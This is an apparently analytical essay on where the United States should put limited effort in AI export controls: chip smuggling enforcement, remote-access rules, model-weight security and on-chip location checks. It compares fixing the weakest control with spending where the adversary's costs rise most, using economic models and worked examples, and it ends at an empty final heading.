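# Where limited effort in AI controls does most good: repairing the weakest control or adding new ones

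## The four controls and the limited effort behind them

The United States tries to keep the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and the means of building them, from rival states, above all China. It licenses exports of advanced chips, has begun to regulate the renting of those chips over a network, and relies on American AI companies to guard the models they have trained. Money, staff and political attention are too limited to do everything at once, so someone has to decide where to put additional effort. One rule is to repair whichever control is easiest to get past. Another is to spend where each dollar adds most to the adversary's costs or delays, even if the control there is not the weakest.

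### What the United States controls, and why

AI developers need chips to train a model on enormous quantities of data, and more chips to run the finished model for its users. Graphics processing units suit both jobs because they do very many calculations in parallel. American companies, chiefly Nvidia and AMD, design the best ones, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. China's chipmakers lag in design, but Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, puts more weight on their inability to make as many advanced chips as Chinese AI companies want. Washington has tried to preserve that shortage by restricting exports of chipmaking machines since the first Trump administration and of the chips themselves since the Biden administration. Its reasons are economic and military. FDD Action's *Request for Inclusion of AI Export Control Provisions in the FY2027 NDAA* (2026), a letter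 to congressional leaders signed by 22 Washington policy analysts and advocates, points to the Chinese army's interest in AI for drone warfare and psychological operations.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export rules, issues the licences and enforces both. It bars the most advanced chips from China, including Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Policy on the H200, one generation older, has swung back and forth. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming it would refuse H200 licences and began judging applications case by case, capping total shipments of each chip at half its US sales. Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s to China.

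A company can use chips it does not own by renting time on them in a data centre abroad. This is called remote access, and for years the export rules did not cover it because nothing crossed a border. A rule that BIS issued in November 2026 now covers part of it.

The last thing to protect is the trained model. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. Export licences do little to stop theft, so protecting the weights falls mainly to the companies that hold them. Weight security does not prevent distillation, in which someone sends a model many queries and trains another model on the answers, because this does not require copying the weights.

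The routes by which a restricted buyer can get computing power or a model are smuggling, renting, licensed purchase, domestic production and theft. To compare what arrives by different routes, analysts convert chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. The conversion is rough because a chip's usefulness depends on how fast it reads from memory as well as how fast it calculates. Nvidia designed the H20, for example, to fall below the American thresholds of the time. Khawam judges that it would probably also fall below the calculating-speed limits in a bill now before Congress, but might exceed the bill's separate limits on memory.

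Not everyone accepts the aim. David Sacks, as the White House's AI adviser, argued that Washington keeps leverage when Chinese AI systems run on American chips, and that strict controls push buyers towards Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* calls the loss of the Chinese market to Huawei the strongest argument against tighter rules. Anyone persuaded by this argument would put less effort into all chip controls, but not into guarding weights, because that doesn't lose American sellers any customers.

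### Four places to put more effort

Congress could pay for more enforcement of existing export rules through the BIS budget, which funds agents who investigate suspected smuggling and make end-use checks. These are visits to confirm that an exported item is at the location and with the user specified in the licence or sale. BIS can also add a company to its Entity List, which bars anyone from sending that company controlled goods without a licence. Exporters pay their own staff to screen customers.

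Controlling remote access would mean requiring a licence to use a chip over a network as well as to ship it. BIS would write and enforce the rules, while cloud companies and data-centre operators would do the daily work of finding out who their customers really are and turning some of them away. These companies would also bear most of the cost, in compliance staff and lost rental income.

Improving the security of model weights is mostly a job for AI developers. They can reduce the number of employees with access to the files, isolate the machines that hold them, vet staff and monitor their networks for large transfers. Developers pay for this from their security budgets, and it also slows research because engineers can't open the files as easily. Government can contribute intelligence about attackers, testing, or a subsidy.

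Controls built into the chips are called hardware-enabled mechanisms. They are functions in a chip, its firmware or its server that report on or limit where and how people use the chip. Location verification, which checks that a chip is where its owner says it is, has come closest to becoming law, through a bill called the Chip Security Act. Nvidia and its competitors would have to build the function and pay for the engineering, passing on what they could to buyers, and BIS would have to act on the reports.

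### What runs short

These options draw on different resources, only some of which overlap. The money Congress appropriates each year can pay for more BIS agents, more licensing officers or engineers who can interpret a chip's location reports. It cannot pay to secure a private company's network unless Congress sets up a programme for that purpose.

Salaries understate how scarce investigators are, because experience takes years to build and one case can occupy a team for a long time. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises press reports that Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of smuggling, before the Justice Department took over the case.

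Three of the four options compete for rule-writers' time. The January 2026 rule on H200s required BIS to set technical thresholds and a volume cap, and to create a system of certificates in which exporters vouch for their Chinese customers' own screening. The same bureau then had to produce the November rule on remote access, and the Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to write another technical rule. Weight security takes no time from BIS when developers pay for it themselves, so it competes with the other three only where it needs government money or legislation.

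Companies' compliance and security budgets respond to fear of penalties and embarrassment. After hearing Nvidia's general counsel testify, Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the company had probably had "controls like a video game chip making company", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Mast is a critic of Nvidia and was describing closed testimony, but the company's later steps suggest it could have done more. Tom's Guide's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling* lists a new chief compliance officer, a vice president for global intelligence and a board committee on national security and export controls.

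Allies' goodwill is the resource Washington finds hardest to replenish. The Netherlands and Japan make much of the equipment that chip factories need, and the Dutch firm ASML expects China to supply about 20 per cent of its revenue this year. Singapore and Malaysia host data centres that rent to Chinese companies, and Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that the November rule added licensing requirements for chips going to both countries. American investigators also need help from these governments' police and customs officers to trace smuggled servers.

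### The 2027 defence bill

A place in a must-pass law is a different kind of scarce resource. Congress has passed the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets military policy, every year for half a century. A measure inside it does not need a separate vote, and a president would have to veto the whole defence bill to stop it. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump wants so much from this year's bill that he will have to sign almost anything in it. However, the NDAA authorises spending while separate appropriations bills provide the money, so it can give BIS a new duty without funding the staff to carry it out.

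Sponsors cannot always keep a measure in the final bill. In 2025 the Senate passed the Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority in buying AI chips, but negotiators dropped it from the final defence bill after Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it. Other China measures survived that year. *Select Committee Victories Pass the House In the NDAA* (2025), from the House Select Committee on China, lists limits on American investment abroad and the BIOSECURE Act.

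For the 2027 bill, FDD Action asked in its letter for five sets of provisions. Three of the corresponding bills have got through: the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. The stand-alone bill on remote access and a bill to punish distillation have not, although OVERWATCH now includes language on remote access. None of the five requests concerned the security of weights.

The House passed its version of the NDAA in July 2026 by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). It contained no comparable chip provisions (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*), so the three bills depended on the Senate's text and on the negotiators who merge the two versions. In November, a scandal over Nvidia's connections with Megaspeed raised the political pressure. On 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive,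 Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Republican leaders were also short of time, since Democrats take control of both chambers in January.

Shortly before that hearing, Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, agreed to put the three bills in the final defence package. According to the Bloomberg reporter Eastland, he was the last lawmaker whose consent the bills needed. Eastland's unnamed sources said that the bills had changed little and that the package could appear within days. As of 3 December 2026, the negotiators had published no final text, and neither chamber had voted on one. Last year, according to O'Connor at the Taiwan Security Monitor, the committees released their text on 7 December, the House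 passed it three days later and the Senate was due to take it up the following week. At a similar pace, this year's votes would fall in mid-December.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern, and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. Eastland says the sales ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe a revised version from November that would make it permanent. The published text will need to be checked to resolve the difference.

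As the bill stood in January, Khawam writes, its second mechanism would require Commerce to notify two congressional committees at least 30 days before licensing slightly weaker chips such as the H200, and Congress could use that time to pass a resolution blocking the sale. The mechanism is modeled on the law on arms exports, under which members of Congress have introduced about 300 such resolutions without ever stopping a sale, because a president can veto them. Khawam thinks the real influence comes earlier, in private talks before the formal notice. If so, the bill would keep chips out of China mainly through its outright ban, and the review would mostly make each approval slower and more public.

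The MATCH Act concerns China's domestic chip production, which none of the four options addresses. It directs American officials to negotiate with key allies over sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and afterwards to impose American controls on foreign companies' sales. According to FDD Action's letter, China cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, but it still has an older type that lets Huawei produce capable if less efficient chips. An earlier draft barred firms such as ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China, but negotiators have softened this so that the firms would need American permission instead. MATCH uses up allied goodwill and a place in the defence bill that other controls could have used.

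### What "weakest" can mean

Officials who want to repair the weakest control have to decide what makes a control weak. The weakest could be the one that is easiest to get past, measured by the money, delay and risk of prosecution a buyer faces for each H100-equivalent obtained. It could also be the one that the most computing power gets past, or the one that people watch least, where a breach would take longest to discover.

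The three answers can differ. A control can permit many sales without any chips being shipped, as with licensed purchase. By May 2026 Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues cite, but none had shipped. Khawam writes that American licence terms delayed shipments and that the Chinese government told its companies to hold back.

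Cost also varies with quantity. A smuggler may move a few servers cheaply, but a cluster of tens of thousands of chips needs a building and a power supply, and leaves a long paper trail. The cheapest route for a university laboratory may therefore be impractical for a company training a leading model.

Weight theft is especially hard to count. A smuggled server leaves shipping records and an inventory gap, but copying a file leaves the original in place, so the developer may never learn of it. An absence of known thefts could therefore mean that security is good or that nobody is looking. Enforcement statistics have the same problem, because the more closely BIS watches a route, the more violations it finds there, and the worse that control looks beside one that nobody inspects.

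## The case for repairing the weakest control first

A company that wants computing power usually cares more about getting it than about how. If smuggling chips becomes expensive, the company can rent them abroad, and if renting becomes difficult, it can go back to smuggling. Supporters of the weakest-link rule, which is to repair the weakest control first, therefore expect an adversary who knows the available routes to take the easiest one, and they regard effort spent on the others as wasted.

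Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, made this case in January 2026, when the House debated his Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export licensing to remote access. "Our export controls are only as strong as the weakest link," he said (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). He complained that American rules stopped a Chinese company from buying an advanced chip but let it use the same chip through the cloud. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, said that companies should not be able to rent what they cannot buy. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

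No speaker that day estimated how much computing power Chinese companies rented, or how the cost compared with that of smuggling. A legal route can still be expensive, for example if data-centre companies are wary of Chinese customers and charge them more. Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat who supported the bill, said the existing controls were clearly working because China and Russia had tried so hard to get round them. He and Lawler could both be right, because a control can be a real nuisance to the people who avoid it while its protection is still limited by the cost of the cheapest way round it.

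### Protection as a minimum

Economists worked out the arithmetic long before anyone applied it to AI chips. Jack Hirshleifer, of the University of California, Los Angeles, published the theory in a 1983 paper on public goods, which are benefits, such as national defence, that everyone in a community shares. He pointed out that the smallest contribution sometimes determines the amount of a public good, whereas economists had usually assumed that the amount was the sum of all contributions. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), a short correction to that paper, expresses this as X = min(xᵢ), where xᵢ is the contribution of person i and X is what the whole community gets.

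Varian's 2004 chapter *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the formula with a city wall of uneven height. Attackers come over at the lowest point, so adding stones anywhere else does not help. Varian contrasts this with two other cases. In the first, the wall's strength depends on the builders' total work, so every stone helps. In the second, which Hirshleifer called "best shot", the city has several walls and only the highest matters.

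For export controls, each route's contribution is the extra cost it adds to a chip. If the routes add c₁, c₂, …, cₙ, ranked from cheapest to most expensive, protection is min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ) = c₁. Increasing the cost of the cheapest route by d raises protection by d or c₂ − c₁, whichever is smaller.

Suppose a buyer wants 100,000 chips and has three routes, which add $5,000, $12,000 and $30,000 to the price of each chip. Any of them can carry the whole order, so the buyer uses the first for everything and pays $500 million extra. If officials raise the cost of the first route by $7,000 per chip, it costs the same as the second, and the buyer's extra cost rises by $700 million to $1.2 billion. If they do this to the second route instead, the buyer keeps using the first and still pays $500 million extra.

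Repairing the first control stops helping once its route costs the buyer as much as the second route. Making the first route $20,000 more expensive would also add only $700 million, because the buyer would switch to the second at $12,000. At that point the two controls are equally weak, and officials must strengthen both. Raising the buyer's cost from $12,000 to $30,000 a chip would add another $1.8 billion, but officials would need to make both routes $18,000 more expensive. Each further step takes more effort than the last for the same gain.

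Officials may not need to go so far. If a chip is worth at most $20,000 above its ordinary price to this buyer, they can stop the trade by raising the cost of the first two routes to just over $20,000, and the third needs no attention. Varian reaches a similar conclusion from a model in which the outcome depends on the difference between one defender's effort and one attacker's. If the defender's costs are lower than the attacker's relative to what each has at stake, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter further attempts. If they are higher, the defender has to make as much effort as it can. China's government and its largest AI companies have a great deal at stake, so it is hard to assume they would give up at a modest price.

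The example leaves out what officials must spend to make a route more expensive. Repairing the weakest control could cost a lot, perhaps because it requires the help of a reluctant foreign government. In this example, that might be a reason to leave the controls as they are, but not to work on the second route alone, which would add nothing to the buyer's bill. Someone who spent wherever the adversary's costs rose most per dollar would therefore still work on the first route.

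The cheapest route may also be one that the available controls can't affect. If the cheapest option were Chinese-made chips that did the same job for an extra $4,000 each, making smuggling or renting harder would not raise the buyer's costs. Only measures that limit Chinese production, such as restrictions on chipmaking equipment, would then help.

### Why the weak controls stay weak

In reality, many companies and governments each look after part of the system, rather than one set of officials choosing among all the routes as assumed so far. Varian mainly studies what happens when each decides for itself. In his model, participant i gains vᵢ if the system holds and pays cᵢ for each unit of effort. P(x) is the probability that the system holds when effort is x, and P′(x) is the rate at which more effort raises that probability. Each participant would like to raise its effort until vᵢP′(x)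 = cᵢ, where the gain from a little more effort equals its cost.

In a weakest-link system, effort above the lowest level has no effect, so nobody will do more than the least willing participant. The participant with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost therefore sets the reliability of the whole system. For data centres, this suggests that screening as a whole will be only as good as that of the operator that would lose the most rental income by refusing Chinese customers and has the least to fear from accepting them.

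Varian also finds that weakest-link systems become less reliable as more participants join, if effort is harder for some than for others, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds it very hard. Each new country that hosts large data centres, and each new company that rents out chips, could add a lax operator. When only the total effort matters, adding participants makes a system more reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who can supply effort easily.

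When everyone acts at once, Varian's model has many stable outcomes, including some in which everybody does very little because nobody gains by trying harder alone. Only the best of these outcomes remains when participants act in turn and can see what the others have done. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1987) supports this with laboratory evidence that people who contributed in sequence behaved much as the theory predicts, while those who contributed simultaneously made only partial progress towards the ideal. These experiments tested how people contribute to a shared good, so they are better evidence about cooperation among defenders than about smugglers.

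Varian's results also imply that strict liability, under which a party pays for the harm a failure does to others however careful it was, works badly in a weakest-link system. Everyone's care is necessary, but someone who expects full compensation for any failure has no reason to take care. Varian therefore recommends a standard of due care, with penalties only for those who fall below it. For export controls, this would mean a common minimum of customer screening for every seller and data-centre operator, with no benefit from exceeding it unless everyone did.

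### When routes are not interchangeable

The minimum formula assumes that the routes are perfect substitutes and that each has unlimited capacity. If the cheapest route has limited capacity, the buyer also has to use more expensive ones, so raising the cost of those routes does some good.

Routes can also differ in what they supply. A company that rents chips depends on an operator who can cut it off, while a company that has smuggled them in can keep using them. Hirshleifer's correction has a formula for cases between a sum and a minimum: X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where the contributions are ranked from smallest to largest and the w's are weights. The pure weakest-link case is one end of this range, with a first weight of one and the rest zero. The ordinary sum is the other end, with every weight equal to one. If the second-weakest control had a weight of 0.3, strengthening it by $7,000 a chip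 would count for $2,100, compared with nothing under the pure minimum. Hirshleifer was writing about neighbours contributing to a public good, and nobody has measured such weights for chip controls.

Model weights fit the rule least well. A thief who copies a leading model's weights still needs chips to run it, and many more to train a successor, so stolen weights and smuggled chips are often complements. An adversary who needs both must spend money and effort on each, and strengthening either control raises the total. This is closer to Varian's case of total effort.

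Two controls on the same route add to each other, as when a smuggler has to deceive an inspector and also disable a function inside the chip that reports its location. The weakest-link rule is most convincing for alternative routes to the same goal, such as different ways of getting chips or different ways of breaking into one developer's network. It gives much less guidance on how to divide money between protecting chips and protecting model weights.

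### When the adversary doesn't know the easiest route

The argument also assumes that the adversary knows what each route costs. Suppose the buyer in the example has never heard of the $5,000 route and is using the $12,000 one. Adding $7,000 to the cost of the second route would then cost the buyer $700 million, which should be impossible under the rule. The gain would last only until someone told the buyer about the cheaper route. Brokers have every reason to do that, so officials would be unwise to count on a buyer's ignorance for long, particularly if the buyer is a large, well-funded company.

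Bank fraud is a good example of how quickly attackers can learn. After British banks replaced signatures with chips and PINs, fraud in shops fell, as the banks had expected, and so did fraud with lost and stolen cards in Britain (Böhme and Moore 2010). But criminals soon began to use cloned British cards at foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection, and fraud that needs no physical card, such as online fraud, rose much higher than the banks had forecast. Many banks later gave customers devices that checked PINs for online payments too. Böhme and Moore also point out that criminals who run networks of hijacked computers gather at the most irresponsible internet providers, and move when a provider cleans up or shuts down.

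Card fraudsters can probably adapt faster than companies assembling large chip clusters, since they can test a stolen card in minutes for almost nothing. The banks' experience suggests that determined attackers look for the next weakest point, but it is weaker evidence of how fast Chinese AI companies could change procurement routes.

### When the defender doesn't know it either

Officials may also be wrong about which control is the weakest. Suppose they know the costs in the example but not whether smuggling or renting is the $5,000 route, and they think there is a 60 per cent chance it is smuggling. If they make smuggling $7,000 more expensive, they have a 60 per cent chance of adding $700 million to the buyer's bill, or $420 million on average. If they make each route $3,500 more expensive, they are certain to add $350 million. Concentrating on smuggling adds more on average, but has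 a 40 per cent chance of adding nothing.

Böhme and Moore offer a third choice, which is to wait and see where the attacks come from. In their iterated weakest link model, one defender protects an asset against several possible attacks over many rounds. The defender knows the price of each defence but has only a rough idea of what each attack would cost the attacker, who knows these costs exactly. In each round the defender decides which defences to buy, and the attacker uses the cheapest attack still open if it is profitable. A successful attack costs the defender money but also reveals the weak point, which the defender can repair before the next round.

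Böhme and Moore's published example has an asset worth $1 million that earns 5 per cent and faces 25 possible attacks. The cheapest attack costs the attacker an expected $15,000, and each of the others costs $1,000 more than the one before. The defender loses $25,000 in each successful attack. They calculated the defender's best strategy at different levels of uncertainty, once for a defender with a single chance to invest and once for a defender who can add defences later.

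| Uncertainty about attack costs | Defences bought, single chance | Rounds with an attack | Defences bought at the start, more chances later | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 (moderate) | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

A defender who knows what each attack costs blocks the 11 that cost no more than the $25,000 at stake. A moderately uncertain defender with only one chance to buy defences buys an extra one in case the estimates are slightly wrong. But a very uncertain defender with one chance buys nothing, because a single cheap attack left open would make all the other defences useless, and the defender has little idea which attacks are cheap.

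The defender who can invest again does better by buying fewer defences at first. At moderate uncertainty it buys nine instead of 12 and suffers more attacks, but its return on security spending rises from 31.2 to 52.8 per cent because it spends the rest of its money only on weaknesses that attackers have found. Böhme and Moore conclude that some breaches are a side effect of a sensible strategy. They add that a moderately uncertain defender should buy more at first if defences need a large initial investment.

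BIS already relies partly on patching gaps after smugglers have used them. When it uncovers a smuggling network, it adds the companies to the Entity List and tells exporters what to look for. Blocking every possible method in advance would use up much of its budget on methods no smuggler would have tried. Patching afterward is therefore defensible for smuggling controls, as long as investigators notice the shipments fairly soon and no single shipment is large enough to matter much.

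### When waiting costs too much

Waiting makes sense in the model because the losses are small and the defender survives them. A successful attack takes 2.5 per cent of the asset's $1 million value. At moderate uncertainty, attacks in 6.1 per cent of rounds cost an average of about $1,500 a round, compared with the $50,000 the asset earns. If each attack instead destroyed the whole asset, the average loss at the same frequency would be $61,000 a round, more than the asset earns. Böhme and Moore did not publish that case, and a defender facing it would surely buy more defences at the start, but the advice to wait depends heavily on the size of a single loss.

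The government can limit some losses of chips and models afterwards more easily than others. It can order a data centre to stop renting to a customer, though the customer keeps any model it has already trained there. Smuggled chips are harder to recover and they keep working, but one shipment is usually a small part of what a large developer needs. Stolen weights are the worst case because a thief can get the entire model at once. The developer can't retrieve every copy, and repairing the network afterwards protects only the next model. The stolen model loses value as better ones appear, which limits the loss, but for a model with dangerous capabilities the loss could still be far larger than the cost of protecting it earlier.

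The defender also has to notice an attack to learn from it. An unnoticed theft of weights would lead to no repair.

The defender in the model also counts only its own losses. Böhme and Moore acknowledge this, and say that governments may need to step in when a defender's rational delay harms other people. An AI developer deciding how much to spend on security considers the revenue and reputation it might lose, but much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on others, so a level of risk the company accepts could be unacceptable to the government.

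Defenders can also pay to reduce their uncertainty before an attack. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends Böhme and Moore's model by adding a stage in which a software developer looks for security problems before release. By spending at this stage, the defender learns more about where the weaknesses are and also makes attacks more expensive. An AI developer can do something similar by hiring specialists to try to steal its weights, which reveals at least some of the weak points without losing the model to a real attacker.

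## The case for spending where it costs the adversary most

Supporters of the cost-imposition rule accept that some chips will get past any control, and judge a control by the money or delay it forces on the other side for each dollar the defender spends. By that standard, a control that smugglers often beat can still be worth paying for if the chips they deliver arrive late and at a high price. FDD (2025), the think tank associated with FDD Action, defends American chip policy on these grounds, arguing that well-targeted controls "need not be perfect to be powerful" because they raise China's costs and lengthen its timelines. Sanders, quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*, says that even at current levels of smuggling the controls "impose a large differential cost on China's AI development".

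Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, also said that controls could "impose costs on adversaries and, over time, degrade their battlefield capabilities" if governments made them robust, durable and comprehensive (quoted in Steinfeld, 2025).

### A strategy from the Cold War

The idea predates chip controls. Andrew Marshall developed it at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, in a report since published in German as *Langfristiger Wettbewerb mit den Sowjets* (RAND, 1972). He expected the arms race with the Soviet Union to continue whatever the two governments agreed in arms talks. American planners had a more or less fixed budget in each period. If they spent too much of it on protection against unlikely threats, they would have too little left for likelier ones, or for measures that made existing Soviet problems worse. Marshall thought the United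 States could probably force the Soviet Union to spend more in some areas, leaving it less for the weapons Americans had more reason to fear. To find those areas, planners had to identify where the United States was ahead and where the Soviets struggled.

Andre's *Competitive Strategies* sums up Marshall's aim as reaching American goals at less cost than the Soviets would incur in pursuing theirs. Caspar Weinberger, Ronald Reagan's defence secretary, made the approach a formal Pentagon programme in 1986. The B-1 bomber is a well-known success story. According to a think-tank study described in *Foreign Policy* (2012), it made the Soviet military invest in air defences at the expense of offensive forces. The bomber did not have to be impossible to shoot down to have this effect.

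Mahnken (2014), in *Cost-Imposing Strategies*, applied the idea to American strategy in Asia. He later distinguished it from denial in a War on the Rocks article about small states under pressure from larger neighbours. A state practises denial by hardening itself so that coercion fails, and imposes costs by burdening the coercer heavily enough that it reconsiders. Chip controls do some of both, since some chips never arrive and others arrive late and at a higher price. However, FDD's argument only requires Chinese AI development to become slower and more expensive, whether or not China reconsiders.

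Kenneth Ekman, a US Air Force colonel who had analysed aircraft budgets at the Pentagon, warns in *Winning the Peace Through Cost Imposition* (2014) that histories of cost imposition mostly include successes, count the costs incompletely and leave it unclear whether anyone planned the result. The battleship Dreadnought, which historians often credit with imposing heavy costs on Germany before the First World War, was also expensive for Britain. Germany had to change its shipbuilding and redesign the Kiel Canal to fit larger vessels. But Britain had the biggest navy, and the new design made many of its own ships obsolete. The Royal Navy retired 150 of them and bought replacements that cost up to 30 per cent more than the previous class. At least one assessment concluded that the two countries had devoted equivalent resources to modernising their navies.

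Ekman also recalls a budget discussion about two fighter programmes, one clearly more capable and better value. A colleague defended the other by saying it would "impose costs" on an adversary, and Ekman, who did not know what that meant, gave way. People could defend almost any programme this way unless they also had to estimate the costs.

### The rule as a ratio

The estimate for each control is the ratio r = ΔC/Δs, where Δs is the defender's extra spending on that control and ΔC is the resulting increase in the adversary's total costs. If $10 million of extra enforcement adds $140 million to a buyer's total costs, the ratio is 14.

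Officials have to measure ΔC after the adversary has adjusted, because a buyer who switches routes avoids part of the added cost. Andre describes how Pentagon planners worked through at least three steps: an American move, the Soviet response and the American answer. For weapons, *Development and Analysis of Military Cost-Imposing Actions* (2024) similarly estimates how much an opponent would respond to maintain its overall effectiveness. For chips, the equivalent is the cost of getting the same computing power through the remaining routes.

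Suppose the ratio is 14 at one control and 7 at another. Moving $1 million from the second to the first adds $14 million to the adversary's costs and removes $7 million. Officials should keep moving money until the ratios are equal, when moving more would gain nothing. The gap usually narrows as money moves because investigators and engineers tend to use their best opportunities first, so the ratio falls where spending grows and rises where it shrinks.

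Some controls may get no money, because the first dollar spent on them would do less than the last dollar spent elsewhere. The Pentagon made this kind of choice when it decided not to match the Soviet Union's heavy investment in civil defence. Sullivan's policy of a "high fence around a small yard" also concentrates on a small part of trade and leaves the rest alone. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) describes it as cutting off only advanced technology with military relevance.

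### Three routes with limited capacity

The buyer in the earlier example wants 100,000 chips and has routes that add $5,000, $12,000 and $30,000 to the price of each. If these routes can carry only 20,000, 50,000 and 100,000 chips respectively, the buyer fills the two cheaper routes and gets the remaining 30,000 chips through the most expensive one.

| Extra cost per chip | Capacity | Chips bought | Extra cost to the buyer | Added if the route becomes $7,000 more expensive |
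|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | $100 million | $140 million |
| $12,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | $600 million | $350 million |
| $30,000 | 100,000 | 30,000 | $900 million | $210 million |

The buyer pays $1.6 billion extra in total. Raising the cost of the $5,000 route by $7,000 per chip adds only $140 million, because few chips travel that way, while the same increase on the $12,000 route adds $350 million. It also adds more on the $30,000 route, which has the strongest control, than on the $5,000 route, which has the weakest.

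The price of these improvements also matters. If making the $5,000 route $7,000 more expensive costs $10 million, the ratio for that route is 14. The $12,000 route is the better choice as long as the same increase there costs less than $25 million, 2.5 times as much. Above that, officials should work on the weakest control.

To see how the ratios level out, suppose officials have $30 million to spend in blocks of $10 million. On the $5,000 route, successive blocks raise the adversary's cost per chip by $7,000, $3,000 and $1,000. On the $12,000 route, they raise it by $4,000, $2,000 and $1,000.

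| Block of $10 million | Added to the buyer's bill by spending on the $5,000 route | Added by spending on the $12,000 route |
|---|---|---|
| First | $140 million | $200 million |
| Second | $60 million | $100 million |
| Third | $20 million | $50 million |

The best plan is to spend two blocks on the $12,000 route and one on the $5,000 route, which adds $440 million to the adversary's costs. A fourth $10 million block would add $60 million on the $5,000 route or $50 million on the $12,000 route, so the returns are nearly equal at 6 and 5 times the spending. The weakest-link rule would first spend a block on the $5,000 route, bringing it level with the $12,000 one, and then a block on each, for a total of $400 million. The two rules differ more if officials have only $10 million, which would add $140 million under the weakest-link rule and $200 million under the cost-imposition rule.

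### When the two rules agree

If the routes are interchangeable and each can carry the whole order, the ratio is zero for every control except the weakest. Under both rules, anything officials spend on the routes then goes to that control.

If two routes are tied as the easiest for the adversary, strengthening only one gains nothing, because the adversary can take the other. A planner who evaluated each route separately would therefore strengthen neither. The planner has to treat strengthening both as a single project and compare the total effort with how much harder it makes the attack.

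When routes have limited capacity, the ratio for a route the buyer is using is r = q × k, where q is the number of chips that travel by that route and k is how much each dollar the defender spends raises the cost of each chip. The formula holds until the route becomes more expensive than another with room to spare, which happens at $30,000 a chip in this example. Buyers fill the cheap routes first, so a route's ease of use affects q, but ease of use alone isn't a reason to spend there. Even a very weak control can have a low ratio if its route carries few chips or if the control is expensive to improve.

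The rules again lead to the same choice for small buyers. Someone who wants 15,000 chips can get them all by the $5,000 route, so making the other routes more expensive has no effect on that buyer. Officials worried about university laboratories and officials worried about the largest AI companies could therefore reasonably choose different controls for the same three routes.

### The most vulnerable information is not always worth protecting

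Security economists have studied controls that are expensive to improve. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002), a firm decides how much to spend on protecting one set of information, such as a customer list. The information's vulnerability, v, is the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more. L is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that someone attacks. Spending z more lowers the chance that an attack succeeds to S(z, v), so the net benefit is [v − S(z, v)]L − z. The firm should spend until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by one dollar.

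Gordon and Loeb tried two kinds of formula for S. With S = v/(αz + 1)^β, where α and β measure how productive security spending is, the firm should spend more on more vulnerable information once the vulnerability is high enough to justify any spending. With S = v^(αz + 1), the best amount to spend rises with vulnerability at first, then falls back to zero. Under this second formula, when L is $400,000 and α is 0.00001, the firm should spend nothing if the vulnerability is below about 0.1 or above about 0.7. The first $10,000 reduces the expected loss by about $13,400 if the vulnerability is 0.5, but by only about $3,800 if it is 0.9.

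The paper's example is the news that a company wants to sell one of its divisions. So many employees and business contacts could leak it that even mild secrecy may cost too much. Smuggling through many small resellers may be similar, because catching one leaves the buyer with many others. But the result shows only that the most vulnerable asset is not always the one to protect. Whether it applies to a particular chip control depends on how quickly spending on that control reduces leaks.

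For both formulas, Gordon and Loeb also found that a firm should never spend more than 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the loss it would expect without extra security. A firm with an expected loss of $200,000 would spend at most about $74,000, and often much less. This ceiling depends on each extra dollar reducing the expected loss slightly, and by less than the dollar before. If protection works all at once or not at all, it could make sense to spend $190,000 to remove an expected loss of $200,000. Isolating the machines that hold a model's weights may be closer to this all-or-nothing case, since a half-finished job could leave a thief an easy way in.

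Gordon and Loeb say that their model is not meant for national assets or catastrophic losses, so the 37 per cent ceiling is of little use in deciding how much a government should spend on protecting an AI model with dangerous capabilities. The Gordon-Loeb model also treats the threat as fixed, whereas smugglers change routes. And it counts the losses that the defender avoids, while the cost-imposition rule counts the adversary's costs. These amounts can differ widely because China's losses are not equal gains for the United States.

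### A buyer who will pay

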